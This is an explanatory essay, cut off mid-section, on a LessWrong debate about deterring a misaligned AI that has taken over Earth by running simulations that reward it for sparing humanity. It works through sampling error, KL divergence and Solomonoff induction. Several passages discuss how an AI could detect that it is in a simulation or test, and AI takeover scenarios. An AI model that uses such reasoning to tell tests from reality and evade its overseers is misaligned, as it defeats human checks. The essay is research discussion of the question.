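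Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the corresponding claim in reply to Matolcsi's quantum wheel. He thought the argument should work "without simulations and without the multiverse" for an agent that roughly follows UDT and has a reasonable prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence). The multiverse is unnecessary because *w* can be the prior probability that humans win, whether or not a branch exists in which they do. The simulations are unnecessary because the survivors only have to find out what an AI would have done. If they can predict this accurately without simulations, they can draw a type at random, predict its behaviour, and fill ten planets with whatever it wants. Matolcsi accepted this and asked only whether a random draw would still be enough, so that no civilization had to deal with every possible AI, and Greenblatt thought it would.

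This requires a lot of the AI, because in a single world where humans have lost, an updateless AI gives up the Earth for the sake of people who would have rewarded it but never came to exist. James Faville, another participant, thought that trading with nonexistent partners would be normal for agents that always want more resources. They care that the partner had some chance of existing and that the terms make up for the risk of getting nothing in return. A paperclip maker that values every planet equally is such an agent. Faville saw less reason for such trades when the aim is insurance, because someone who buys insurance wants to be safe in the world that actually results.

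The prior also has to give human victory a serious chance. An AI that reasoned from the knowledge that humans had lost would set *w* to zero, and sparing them would only make it worse off. UDT requires the AI to judge the policy from the standpoint it had before it learned this, but not everyone accepts that it should.

In the discussion, Anthony DiGiovanni and Wei Dai debated this using the case of a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take the traveller to town only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him from a cash machine on arrival. DiGiovanni, who cares only about the real world, held that a traveller already standing at the machine does better by keeping the money, even if he would earlier have wanted to commit to paying. Dai, who first proposed UDT, found it puzzling that an earlier self would want to overrule a later self that knows more. Dai no longer fully endorses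 the theory. He thought it had many open problems, but it still seemed to him better than any other specific approach he knew.

An AI that shared DiGiovanni's view and knew its world was real would take the Earth. To deter it, the simulators have to keep it uncertain about whether its world is real, which requires running simulations whose AIs resemble the ones that really arise.

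## What it costs to sample from the wrong distribution

The rarity of a type cancels out only if the simulators draw each type as often as physics produces it. Nate Soares's strongest objection is that nobody could meet this condition, though he grants that sampling would work if they did. He argues that the survivors can invent an AI that might have destroyed a civilization, but can't confine themselves to the AIs that really did. If he is right, the number of simulations needed becomes enormous after all, because it doubles with every bit by which their sample falls short.

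### Plausible AIs and real ones

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares began with a case in which sampling seems to succeed. Suppose one branch in a billion contains a civilization competent enough to survive its AI, and all the others perish. Each surviving civilization could pick one lost civilization by tossing 30 quantum coins, which have about a billion possible outcomes, and use a millionth of its resources to save it. On average, each lost civilization would receive a quadrillionth of a universe. (Soares wrote "one-in-a-quintillion", but a billion times a million is a quadrillion.) By the earlier estimate of the universe's matter, that is still enough for 28 trillion Earths.

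Soares argued that the survivors would have to use the coins to pick from a list of civilizations that actually fell, and they have no such list. They can only list civilizations that might have fallen, as far as they can tell, and physics may give most of these almost no measure. He pictured a disk covered in many thin, wiggly curves. Each point on the disk stands for a possible civilization, and the points on the curves are the ones to which physics gives appreciable measure. It is easy to choose a random point and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to choose only points that lie on the real curves. If the curves cover a thousandth of the disk, 999 out of every 1,000 randomly chosen simulations will contain AIs that practically never arise.

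He explained the difficulty with an analogy from physics. Somebody compresses a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) into the corner of a box, then lets it spread through the whole box. After 13 billion years, a physicist measures the pressure and temperature and tries to work out where all the molecules are. The physicist can think for a long time, but has much less computing power than it would take to simulate the gas from the start. The physicist can easily write down a plausible arrangement by scattering the molecules evenly and giving them speeds that suit the temperature. But the real arrangement has a hidden property. If every molecule reversed its direction, they would all retrace their paths to the corner. Almost none of the plausible arrangements would do this.

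The physicist's error is easy to calculate for a simple gas. The laws of motion never take two different starting arrangements to the same later one, so there are exactly as many possible real arrangements as there were ways of filling the corner. If the corner was half the box, each molecule started with half the room it has now, so only one in 2ᴺ plausible arrangements of N molecules would run backwards into the corner. The physicist's error is therefore N bits, which is a thousand bits for a thousand molecules and 6 × 10²³ bits for a mole. The real arrangements also stretch into ever finer threads through the whole space of possible arrangements, rather than staying together in one easily described region, which is why Soares drew curves on a disk.

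Starting the simulation a little earlier hardly helps. The physicist's guess about how the gas was arranged ten minutes ago, when it was very slightly more compressed, would be almost as uncertain as a guess about the present. Soares concluded that the physicist would have to start essentially from the beginning, and that simulators might likewise have to start from the Big Bang. He doubted they could learn which civilizations fell without simulating "a good fraction of a whole quantum multiverse" over 13 billion years.

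If a distant branch of humanity spent a ten-millionth of its universe on improving its estimate of which civilizations fell, Soares thought it would be "very very generous" to assume that the result was within 50 bits of the truth. He thought even mature superintelligences could easily end up 1,000 bits away. He said he was very uncertain about all this, and he gave no calculation for either figure. The gas can't be used to calculate them, because an AI's type includes only what the AI could use to judge whether it is simulated, which is far less than the position of every molecule around it.

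The lower guess, an error of 50 bits, multiplies the resources needed by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If only one branch in a billion survives, that adds another 30 bits, for a total of 80. At 80 bits, a whole universe comes to about 23,000 Earth-mass planets for each lost world. Soares correctly remarked that this is less than one star for each, since a star like the Sun has the mass of about 330,000 Earths. But the AI only has to give up one planet, so the survivors could offer it more than the Earth is worth by giving up less than a hundredth of a percent of what they own. The higher guess, an error of 1,000 bits, multiplies the resources needed by about 10³⁰¹, which is more than any universe could supply.

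### The price for each type

The effect of a wrong sample follows from the earlier condition for sparing humanity. For an AI of type *x* to gain by it, the total reward in each winning world, *KR*, has to exceed

[(1 − *w*) / *w*] · *c* · [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

The last factor is one when the simulators sample from the correct distribution, but an AI whose type is seven times as common in reality as they guessed needs seven times the payment.

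In the earlier example, the true shares of paperclip, obelisk and corkscrew makers were 70, 20 and 10 percent. Suppose the simulators mistakenly reverse these proportions and draw the three types 10, 20 and 70 percent of the time, while everything else stays the same.

| What the AI wants | Real AIs | Simulated AIs (on average) | Probability of being simulated | Reward needed in each simulation |
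|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 630 | 30 | 4.5 percent | more than 21 planets |
| Obelisks | 180 | 60 | 25 percent | more than 3 planets |
| Corkscrews | 90 | 210 | 70 percent | more than 0.43 planets |

With a correct sample, an offer of more than three planets would have persuaded every type. With this sample, an offer of ten planets persuades the obelisk and corkscrew makers, but a paperclip maker that knows these numbers expects to lose half a planet by accepting. Humanity survives in only 270 of the 900 lost worlds. The mistake about corkscrew makers doesn't harm the humans who face them, but it uses up simulations needed for the other types.

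A single number can summarize the mismatch. For each type, take the logarithm of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), which is the number of bits by which the simulators underrate it (or overrate it, if the number is negative). Then average over the AIs that really arise:

D = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *Q*. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the example, the simulators underrate paperclip makers by log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, rate obelisk makers correctly and overrate corkscrew makers by 2.81 bits. So

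D = 0.7 × 2.81 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 2.81 ≈ 1.7 bits.

Because D averages logarithms, 2ᴰ is a typical value of the factor by which the payment has to rise. Here it is about 3.2, between the factors of seven for paperclip makers and one-seventh for corkscrew makers.

### Which bits count

D is easy to confuse with entropy and with cross-entropy, Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(1/*Q*(*x*)). Cross-entropy measures how surprising the real AIs would be, on average, to someone who believed the simulators' guess. It equals the entropy of *P* plus D. The entropy measures the variety among the real AIs, which no guess can reduce, and D measures the error in the simulators' guess.

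| Bits | Three types, guess reversed | Three types, guess correct | 2¹⁰⁰ equally common types, guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the simulators' guess | 1.16 | 1.16 | 100 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.84 | 1.16 | 100 |
| Entropy of the guess minus entropy of the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.68 | 0 | 0 |

Soares used more than one of these. He first wrote that an AI should consider itself 2⁻ᴺ times as likely to be simulated as to be real, where N was the entropy of the distribution from which the simulators sample. Later in the same exchange, he defined N as the cross-entropy between that distribution and the one physics produces. Both versions repeat quetzal_rainbow's mistake, because they would reduce the odds of being simulated by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ for 100-bit AIs even if the simulators sampled perfectly.

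Elsewhere Soares asked how much *more* entropy the simulators' distribution has than the one physics produces. This is closer to correct, and it is exactly right for the gas and the disk. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the excess entropy equals D if a guess spreads its probability evenly over all the possibilities. For other guesses, the two may differ. The reversed guess about paperclips and corkscrews has the same entropy as the true distribution, so the excess is zero, yet the most common AI needs seven times the payment. So Soares's 50 and 1,000 bits are best understood as guesses about D.

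Many small errors can produce a large D because the divergences of independent features add up, as van Erven and Harremoës also show. Suppose the answer to some yes-or-no question about an AI is "yes" 70 percent of the time, but the simulators think both answers are equally likely. This error adds only 0.12 bits to D, but a hundred such independent errors add 12 bits, and about 8,400 add 1,000. If a type depends on thousands of details and the simulators know their frequencies only roughly, Soares's larger figure is quite possible.

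### Deterring most AIs instead of all of them

The simulators don't know which types they have underrated, so they can only raise the payment for every type. To deter all of them, they would have to multiply it by the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), which is seven in the example. The logarithm of this value is at least D and can be much larger.

The same ratio appears in rejection sampling, a standard way of turning draws from a wrong distribution into draws from the right one. As *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) explains, the method keeps each draw with a probability proportional to *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) and discards the others. In the example, it would keep every paperclip maker, one obelisk maker in seven and one corkscrew maker in 49, which restores the true proportions of 70, 20 and 10 percent. On average, one draw in seven is kept. *The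 Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) studies how many draws are necessary if the result only has to be close to the right distribution, in which case the worst ratio can be unlimited. Simulators can make a similar compromise by not trying to deter the few AIs that would require the most simulations.

How much they save depends on how widely the ratio varies among real AIs. This is precisely parallel to importance sampling, in which a statistician wants an average over one distribution, *P*, but can only draw from another, *Q*, and corrects for this by weighting each draw by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). Pollsters do the same when a survey reaches too few young people and they count each young respondent several times. The correction fails if the sample is so small that it probably contains no young people. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance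 sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the statistician needs about 2ᴰ draws. (They use natural logarithms, so they write this as *e*ᴰ.) The estimate is reliable with substantially more draws than this, but with substantially fewer it is likely to be wrong even for the average of a quantity that always equals one.

The threshold for "substantial" depends on how far the logarithm of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) typically deviates from its average, D. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, *x* is the number of successes in N independent trials, and the sampler uses the wrong probability of success. D grows in proportion to N, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of N. When N is large, D therefore largely determines how many samples are needed.

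The example also applies to AIs that differ in a hundred independent yes-or-no details, where each answer is "yes" 70 percent of the time but the simulators assume 50 percent. D is then 11.9 bits.

| Payment multiplied by | Share of real AIs deterred |
|---|---|
| 3,700 (that is, 2ᴰ) | a little over half |
| 1.4 million | about 95 percent |
| 410 trillion | all |

The final row includes the simulations needed to deter a type with "yes" in all hundred places, which accounts for about one real AI in three quadrillion. Leaving out the 5 percent of AIs that are hardest to deter reduces the number of simulations by a factor of nearly 300 million.

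Soares's own pictures allow no such saving. The guessed distribution gives every real arrangement of the gas too little probability by the same factor, and the same is true of every point on the curves if the measure lies evenly along them. Van Erven and Harremoës treat this as a special case, in which the true distribution is the guessed one restricted to a smaller region and the typical ratio equals the worst ratio. If the curves cover 2⁻⁵⁰ of the disk, the share of AIs deterred jumps from none to all as the multiplier on the reward passes 2⁵⁰.

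D can also mislead when a few types dominate the average. Suppose the simulators assign the right probability to 99 percent of real AIs but underestimate the other 1 percent by 10,000 bits. The original payment, with a small margin, still deters 99 percent of the AIs, but D is about 100 bits, which suggests that the payment has to rise by a factor of 10³⁰. With the reversed guess about paperclips, D instead understates the increase needed. Multiplying the payment by 2ᴰ, or 3.2, still doesn't deter the paperclip makers, who are 70 percent of the total.

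Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give a more exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They show that, for sequences of problems that may become harder and harder, importance sampling remains reliable if and only if the number of draws far exceeds *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) for nearly every *x* drawn from the true distribution. The condition for deterring nearly all real AIs has the same form. If the simulators' side wins half the time and an AI gives up one planet by sparing humanity, the number of planets each winning world hands over has to exceed *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) for nearly every AI that really arises. D gives a good idea of how many planets are needed when the ratios are similar for most real AIs, but the simulators' success depends on the ratios themselves.

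### What the AI has to know

An AI will demand the higher payment only if it can tell that its type is under-represented among the simulations, which requires some idea of both how common its type is in reality and how often the simulators draw it. Differences it can't recognize don't affect what it demands. Van Erven and Harremoës give the corresponding mathematical result, which is that ignoring some of the details can lower the divergence between two distributions but never raise it. For example, someone who could measure only the pressure and temperature of a gas couldn't distinguish the real arrangement of its molecules from an invented one that gave the same readings, even if the divergence between the two were many bits.

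The paperclip maker in the example refused ten planets because it knew that the simulators had guessed 10 percent for a type that really makes up 70 percent. Without that knowledge, it can only go by the totals of 900 real AIs and 300 simulated ones, so it assigns a 25 percent probability to being in a simulation and accepts.

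## Whether the AI can tell that the sample was wrong

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi agreed that the simulators would have a problem if the AI knew the distribution of real worlds much better than they did, because it could then tell whether its own world looked like a real one or like one of the simulators' mistakes. But he saw no reason for a young AI that had just taken over a planet to know more about this than the superintelligent advisers of an intergalactic civilization. He and Soares argued about this at length, and Soares eventually conceded the point.

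For example, suppose the simulators can think of 2²⁰ (about a million) types of misaligned AI and find them all equally plausible, but physics produces only 2¹⁰ (1,024) of them, all equally often. The simulators draw from the whole list, so D is ten bits. Their side wins in half of all worlds and runs two simulations in each world it wins.

An AI that knows which 1,024 types are real, and belongs to one of them, should put the odds that it is real at 512 to one, so the simulators would have to offer it more than 512 planets to save one Earth. If the AI doesn't know which types are real, it can only use the total numbers of real and simulated AIs. There are two simulated AIs for every real one, so it will spare humanity for anything more than half a planet.

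### Two AIs and a message from God

Matolcsi devised his story of the paperclip maker and the corkscrew maker to show that the simulators don't need an accurate sample. In the story, God tells both AIs the terms. The AIs have different code, histories and goals, and their worlds look different, but neither can tell which of them is real, so both give up a planet. If the paperclip maker is the real one, it gets nothing in return, while the corkscrew maker gets ten planets. The paperclip maker has taken a good bet and lost, and the humans on its planet survive.

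Soares hid his answer behind a spoiler tag and invited others to work out their own before reading it. He thought the sleight of hand lay in God's announcement that these were the only two AIs, which suggests that they have similar measures. A real AI hears no such announcement. It looks around and concludes that it is somewhere in "Tegmark III", Soares's name for the whole collection of quantum branches, after a classification by the physicist Max Tegmark. It then compares two hypotheses. One is that it lives in base reality, in a branch to which physics gives a high measure. Call the probability of this *p*. The other is that a civilization in such a branch is simulating it. Soares put the probability of this at about

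*p* · 2⁻ᴺ,

where N is the entropy of the distribution from which the simulators sample. Unless they run something like 2ᴺ simulations, the AI will be practically certain that it is real, and nobody can afford to pay ten planets to each of 2ᴺ AIs.

A participant called habryka similarly argued that an AI with a good prior should be able to tell whether it is the kind of AI that would exist in base reality or the kind that would only exist in a simulation. The simulators can't change that prior, and overcoming it would take a great deal of resources because there are too many AIs to simulate. Soares thought this was partly wrong, because the simulators would discard any AI that could tell from the outset that it was simulated. He agreed that there were too many AIs to simulate, and saw this as the central point.

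Matolcsi thought it clearly false that an AI could learn by introspection whether minds like its own arise in reality or in simulations. He argued that, in the worst case, the simulators could rerun biological evolution on physical planets. habryka then largely agreed, explaining that the answer had been written in response to Soares's challenge, without considering the whole context.

Joachim Bartosik, another participant, pointed out that a message from God would itself be strong evidence of a simulation, because if the AI believed the message, it would know that its universe contained a being powerful enough to send it. An AI that came across the same claim in its training data would probably dismiss it as nonsense. This is a fair criticism of the story, but in the proposal nobody sends a message, and the AI has to estimate the measures of real and simulated AIs itself.

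### The same factor on both sides

Matolcsi replied that Soares had applied the factor of 2⁻ᴺ to only one of the two hypotheses. The AI has as much trouble as the simulators in working out which histories physics favours. Before it looks at the details of its world, it has to spread its expectations over the same 2ᴺ plausible histories, so the probability that a real branch would contain exactly this history is also about 2⁻ᴺ, as far as it can tell. The factor therefore cancels, and the AI's odds of being in a simulation depend on the number of simulations and the simulators' chance of winning.

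The cancellation in the earlier calculation required the simulators to sample correctly. This one only requires the AI to be unable to tell how they went wrong. Let P̂(*x*) be the AI's own estimate of how common its type is in reality, and Q̂(*x*) its estimate of how often the simulators draw that type. Its odds of being simulated are then

[*w* · *K* · Q̂(*x*)] / [(1 − *w*) · P̂(*x*)].

The true values of *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) no longer appear. If the AI's two estimates are equal, it will accept the same reward as if the simulators had sampled perfectly.

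The AI may even know that the sample is wrong and be unable to use this knowledge. Suppose, in the example with a million types, that it knows physics produces only 1,024 of them but not which ones. The chance that its own type is among them is 1 in 1,024, and if it is, that type makes up 1 in 1,024 of the real AIs. Multiplying the two gives P̂(*x*) = 2⁻²⁰, which is also the probability that the simulators drew this type. The AI knows that their sample is ten bits off, but it can't tell whether its own type is one that physics doesn't produce.

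### An ideal reasoner

A commenter called dxu thought this argument was "straightforwardly wrong" for one kind of AI, a Solomonoff inductor, which is an idealized reasoner based on the work of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs, which represent simpler explanations, count for more. It then predicts what it will see next by combining the programs' predictions according to their weights. No real computer can do this, because it would take unlimited computation.

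To judge whether it is in a simulation, an inductor has to compare the lengths of the programs that could produce its observations. According to dxu, the programs for a real inductor and a simulated one both begin by computing the quantum multiverse and picking a branch. The program for a real inductor can then read off the inductor's observations, while the program for a simulated one must also locate a spacefaring civilization in that branch and a particular simulation within it. This takes extra bits, so the inductor favours base reality.

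One might object that simulations far outnumber real takeovers, so many more programs describe them. dxu answered that most simulations would run much later, after the multiverse had split into exponentially more branches. Many of these branches would contain no spacefaring civilization, or none that wanted to simulate its ancestors, or none that ran this exact simulation.

The later splitting does no harm by itself. When a branch splits, the measures of its descendants add up to its own, so a program that could end up in any of them loses nothing overall. The result depends on the share of the measure in which somebody runs the simulation, which the calculation already includes.

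Matolcsi thought the two descriptions were equally long. To locate a real AI, the program has to specify a branch, Earth, and a time and place there. To locate a simulated AI, it has to specify a branch, the planet where the server stands, and a time and place on the simulated Earth. If the server seemed to make a difference, the simulators could do without it and let life evolve on a distant physical planet.

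Soares accepted this for simulators who had only one simulation they could run. But if they could run any of 2ᴺ simulations, the program would need N more bits to specify which one, where N is now the cross-entropy between the simulators' distribution and the one that physics produces. He illustrated this with the gas that had once been in the corner of its box.

The example with a million types shows what is missing from this count. Singling out one simulated type from the million takes 20 bits, but singling out one real type from the 1,024 takes ten. Running two simulations in each winning world gives back one bit. If the other parts of the descriptions are equally long, as Matolcsi thought, the real AI's description is shorter by

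20 − 10 − 1 = 9 bits,

and 2⁹ is 512. The inductor therefore reaches the same odds as an AI that knows which types are real. This is no coincidence, since an inductor can work out for itself which histories physics favours. Soares's first formula, by contrast, would have made it about half a million to one that the AI was real. dxu and Soares were therefore right that a perfect reasoner would notice the simulators' error, but Soares's formula exaggerated how much difference it would make.

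However, base reality may not always have the shorter description. In an older debate about Solomonoff induction, the worry was instead that an inductor might trust simulators too much. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains this argument, which comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest program that produces our observations may be one that computes that universe and finds a simulation of ours inside it. The beings who run the simulation could then influence the inductor's predictions by controlling what happens next in the simulation.

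Matolcsi took up this debate in November 2024, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines that humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether to go to war with neighbouring aliens or give in to their territorial demands. The oracle reasons that somebody could use little compute to run millions of short simulations containing only an oracle and its observations, so it is probably in one of them. It expects the simulators to reward the answer that suits their own values, so it tells the humans to give in.

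In the version of this argument that uses program lengths, a single simulation may outweigh base reality if the simulators run it in a part of their universe that takes very few bits to describe. Matolcsi called it "very wacky" to give some moments more weight than others because they are easier to describe. A friend who accepts the idea once told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe was a great benefit to our souls, since people near such a conspicuous event are easier to point to. But if a real AI reasoned this way, the simulators could regain some or all of the bits they had lost through poor sampling by putting their computers somewhere conspicuous.

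A Solomonoff inductor is also an odd model for an AI that is reasoning about what it is running on. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that a Solomonoff inductor doesn't expect to be "running on a computer". It treats the reasoner as outside the world it predicts.

### Minds that never existed

Soares supported dxu with a puzzle associated with the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. In a large enough space of possible arrangements of matter, some consist of a brain with a full set of false memories, surrounded by chaos. A person who remembers an orderly past can't prove that they are not such a brain. Soares answered that the Boltzmann hypothesis explains nothing. It has to specify every detail of what the person observes, because chaos makes no observation more likely than any other. The hypothesis that we live 13 billion years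 down some branch from the Big Bang only has to specify the branch. The hypothesis that we are in a simulation inside such a branch takes the same number of bits, plus those needed to single out the simulation.

Soares then used this against Matolcsi's claim that the AI was as ignorant as the simulators. Nobody, including the AI, can compute the universe from the beginning to check that physics favours their own history. They assume it does because no other explanation is nearly as simple. Soares raised the objection that an AI that physics never produces would reason in the same way and falsely conclude that it existed. He replied that such AIs "don't exist", so none of them makes this mistake.

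This works for AIs that nobody ever creates, but the simulators do create some AIs of types that physics never produces in base reality. In the example with a million types, two of every three AIs are simulated, and all but one in 1,024 of the simulated ones are of these types. If they follow Soares's rule, they wrongly conclude that they are real. An AI that can't tell whether it is one of them has little reason to trust a rule that misleads about two-thirds of the AIs that use it.

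Soares also had doubts about the step, which he called a "too-clever-by-half inelegant hack". He added that nobody yet had a theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe ought to reason about such things. But he didn't expect an AI to worry much about whether it existed, since most humans don't, and he doubted that an AI convinced it was a Boltzmann brain would be capable of killing us.

### The bet and the concession

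By this time neither man thought the other understood him. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that one or three judges they both trusted would side with him after reading either the comments or a four-paragraph summary. Soares was happy to bet $100 that a majority of three judges would agree with the answer he had hidden behind the spoiler tag. They moved to a private document to settle the terms, where Matolcsi persuaded Soares before any judge had seen the case. Matolcsi later recommended such bets to anyone stuck in an endless argument, because this one had forced them both to write statements clear enough for a judge.

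Soares announced that Matolcsi had convinced him of two things.

1. The simulators' distribution need not have more entropy than the one physics produces "in any relevant sense". The simulators may be torn between an enormous number of possible AIs, but the simulations they actually run take place in branches of high measure, just as real takeovers do. They might also be able to use AIs built by real aliens as their sample.
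2. Even if the simulators' distribution does have much more entropy, a misaligned AI should accept the offer if the simulations are convincing. Misaligned AIs as a group then control more of the multiverse, so each can expect to control more as well. This holds at least as long as the AIs can't predict any difference between the values of real and simulated AIs, and an individual AI has no way to tell which kind it is.

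He therefore withdrew his claim that simulators can't concentrate their probability on sufficiently real AIs, calling it "straightforwardly incorrect". He also withdrew his argument that the simulators would be in trouble if they couldn't do this, which he now considered irrelevant because they could. He added that the guess in his earlier comment had been wrong.

Soares still held that the simulation was unnecessary. A civilization could reveal itself to an AI, buy the AI's makers for one star and give the makers a second star, instead of hiding and paying the AI two stars if it gave its makers one. He called this "sale to local aliens", and still expected it to make humans' future more strange than pleasant, because the buyers might want them for many reasons. He conceded that the share of aliens who would buy humans because of an agreement rather than on a whim was larger than his earlier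 arguments had implied. He did not withdraw his separate doubts about how many worlds would survive to make the offer.

His second reason for conceding is much stronger than his first. A distribution can have low entropy and still be badly wrong. If simulators always simulated the same corkscrew maker, their distribution would have zero entropy, but an AI that knew this and wanted anything other than corkscrews would be certain that it was real. The second reason holds even if the simulators guess wrong, provided the AI can't recognize their mistakes, as in Matolcsi's story of the two AIs.

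### dxu's dissent

In about early 2025, a few months after the original post, dxu replied that the argument for Soares's first point still looked wrong. If the simulators are choosing among an enormous number of histories but run only a few, most of those histories never run anywhere. Unless the simulators favour the same histories that physics favours, the few they run will almost certainly differ from anything that happens in base reality. A Solomonoff inductor should therefore expect that it would probably notice if it were in a simulation, so noticing nothing wrong is strong evidence that it is in base reality.

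dxu put this as starkly as possible. Suppose the inductor's observations match one real history of high measure, and no simulators in any branch of appreciable measure happen to have run exactly that history. The inductor would then immediately and correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation.

In the example with a million types, 1,023 of every 1,024 simulated AIs would belong to a type physics never produces. If they could recognize this, they would know they were being tested, spare their humans and collect ten planets each. The real AIs would recognize that physics does produce their type, and would not spare their humans. The simulators would have given nearly all their planets to AIs that were never a danger, and saved no real humans.

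dxu acknowledged that this required the ability to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited reasoner has. The argument carries over to limited AIs only if their ignorance is like that of an ideal reasoner whose observations happen to fit a real history. dxu thought this was the right comparison but invited Soares and Matolcsi to explain why it might be wrong.

One reason is that this comparison assumes the AI knows something it doesn't. A limited AI may have all the data it needs to work out how common its history is, but the calculation could be far too long for it to carry out. Until it has done the calculation, a better model for it is an ideal reasoner that has seen only the features of the world that the AI knows how to interpret. That reasoner would recognize only the errors that affect those features, and would otherwise agree with Matolcsi.

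Soares, replying to dxu, partly agreed. He thought entropy was a reason to expect that in practice it would be "actually pretty hard to fool a superintelligence" about whether it was in base reality, even for another superintelligence. If the simulators couldn't fool the AI, their offer would achieve far less. But he considered the point basically moot, since they could still make deals with AIs built by real aliens. He did not retract his concession, which had always depended on the AI being unable to tell the difference.

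### How much a young AI could notice

An AI might recognize only part of the simulators' error. In the example with a million types, suppose the AI has a test that every real type passes but only some of the simulated ones do. If one in 2ᵇ simulated AIs passes, the AI can notice *b* bits of the error.

| Bits the AI can notice | Share of simulated AIs that pass | Odds of being simulated after passing | Reward needed |
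|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 2 to 1 | more than half a planet |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 to 2 | more than 2 planets |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 to 8 | more than 8 planets |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 to 16 | more than 16 planets |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 to 512 | more than 512 planets |

An offer of ten planets still works if the AI can notice four of the ten bits, but not if it can notice five. So the simulators' error, which Soares guesses might reach 1,000 bits, would not matter if a young AI could notice only a few of them. But the offer must double with each bit the AI notices, so a test that revealed even 100 of them would ruin the scheme.

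The simulators can apply the AI's tests themselves before they run a simulation to the point of takeover, and discard the candidates that fail. If one in 32 passes, they must generate about 32 candidates for each one they keep. This takes more computing power, but they don't have to give away more planets, because they reward only the AIs they keep. Soares had similarly told habryka that the simulators would discard AIs that could tell they were simulated. A young AI can therefore exploit the simulators' error only through a test that they didn't think of or lacked the resources to run.

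Such tests may exist, because the AI in base reality has an advantage too. Its world really did develop from the Big Bang, so its fossils, genomes and starlight agree in every detail without any effort on the AI's part, while simulators would have to produce that consistency. If checking some detail takes much less effort than faking it, even a fairly weak AI might be able to perform a check that a galactic civilization would need a lot of resources to pass. Matolcsi's physical planets would help the simulators, because anything the AI dug up there would have a real history, although the sky would still be false.

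Matolcsi considered it very unlikely that the simulations would fail for this reason. The simulators can interfere with the AI's sensors and even with its thinking. The AI also doesn't know what kinds of computers exist outside its world, where the laws of physics may be different, so it can't be sure what would take too much computing power to fake.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents*, posted to LessWrong in April 2025, proposes simulations in which mathematics and logic appear different. Whenever a simulated mind found an inconsistency, the simulators would rewind its thoughts and edit them so that it never made the discovery. One commenter doubted that anybody would ever understand a superintelligence well enough to deceive every part of it. The author replied that the simulators would have a superintelligence of their own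 by then, and that many of the minds they tested could be much weaker.

Simulators could make a test useless by interfering with an AI's thoughts. If simulated AIs always believe that they have passed, a real AI learns nothing from passing. But an AI that suspects interference has less reason to trust its conclusions about what the simulators want. In reply to the *Karma Tests* post, Matolcsi wrote that an AI in "total Cartesian doubt that extends to logic itself" might be unable to work out whom it was supposed to be kind to, and might decide that the simulators cared about rocks. Soares objected that blocking a superintelligence's internal checks came close to making a threat. Matolcsi was unsure whether tampering with the minds of beings he created would be ethical.

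Some philosophers have questioned whether real and simulated observers have the same evidence. Brian Weatherson raised a worry of this kind in 2003, and Thomas tentatively answers it in *Simulation expectation*. On some views of evidence, somebody who sees a real tree knows something that a simulated person with exactly the same experience doesn't. An AI in base reality might then have evidence that it was real, but it would have to recognize that it had this evidence before it could act on it.

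An AI might also grant that it was probably simulated and decide to ignore the fact. In his post on the Solomonoff prior, Matolcsi wrote that he often thinks he is probably in a simulation but makes his decisions almost as if he were not, because much more depends on them in base reality. A misaligned AI could likewise reason that it has a whole universe to win if it is real. But these higher stakes don't give it a reason not to spare humanity. If it is real, sparing humanity means giving up only the Earth, and if it is simulated, it gains ten planets in the simulators' own universe.

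If the AI is an ideal reasoner, dxu is right that the simulators have to make up for every bit of their error. Matolcsi is right that they don't have to make up for any of it if the AI knows no more than they do about which histories are real. A real AI would start out much closer to Matolcsi's case and might move towards dxu's as it became more intelligent. This is why Matolcsi's terms require the AI to commit itself while it is young. Until then, it may not even run experiments or computations that it expects would take the simulators a great deal of resources to simulate.

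An AI that expects to learn the truth later has no reason to wait. With a two-in-three chance of being simulated, it can expect to gain about 6.3 planets by committing at once. If it investigates first, it fails the test in a simulation and keeps the Earth in reality, which is no better than refusing.

This protects humanity from what the AI might find out after the takeover, but not from what it already knows by then. An AI clever enough to overpower a civilization may have noticed a good deal about its world without deliberately testing it. Five bits of evidence would be enough for it to turn down ten planets in the example, and neither Matolcsi nor Soares estimated how many bits such an AI would notice.

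## Drawing the sample, and the AIs it would leave out

How much a young AI could notice depends on how the simulators produce the AIs they test. In Soares's gas example, filling the corner with fresh gas and letting it spread always produces an arrangement that would return to the corner if run backwards, while guessing where the molecules are almost never does. Simulators could likewise set up a process that resembles the real one and take whatever AI comes out, instead of guessing which AIs physics favours. The discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mentions three ways to do this: rerun the invention of AI in a computer, let life evolve on watched planets, or wait for real aliens to build a misaligned AI.

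### Computers, planets and aliens

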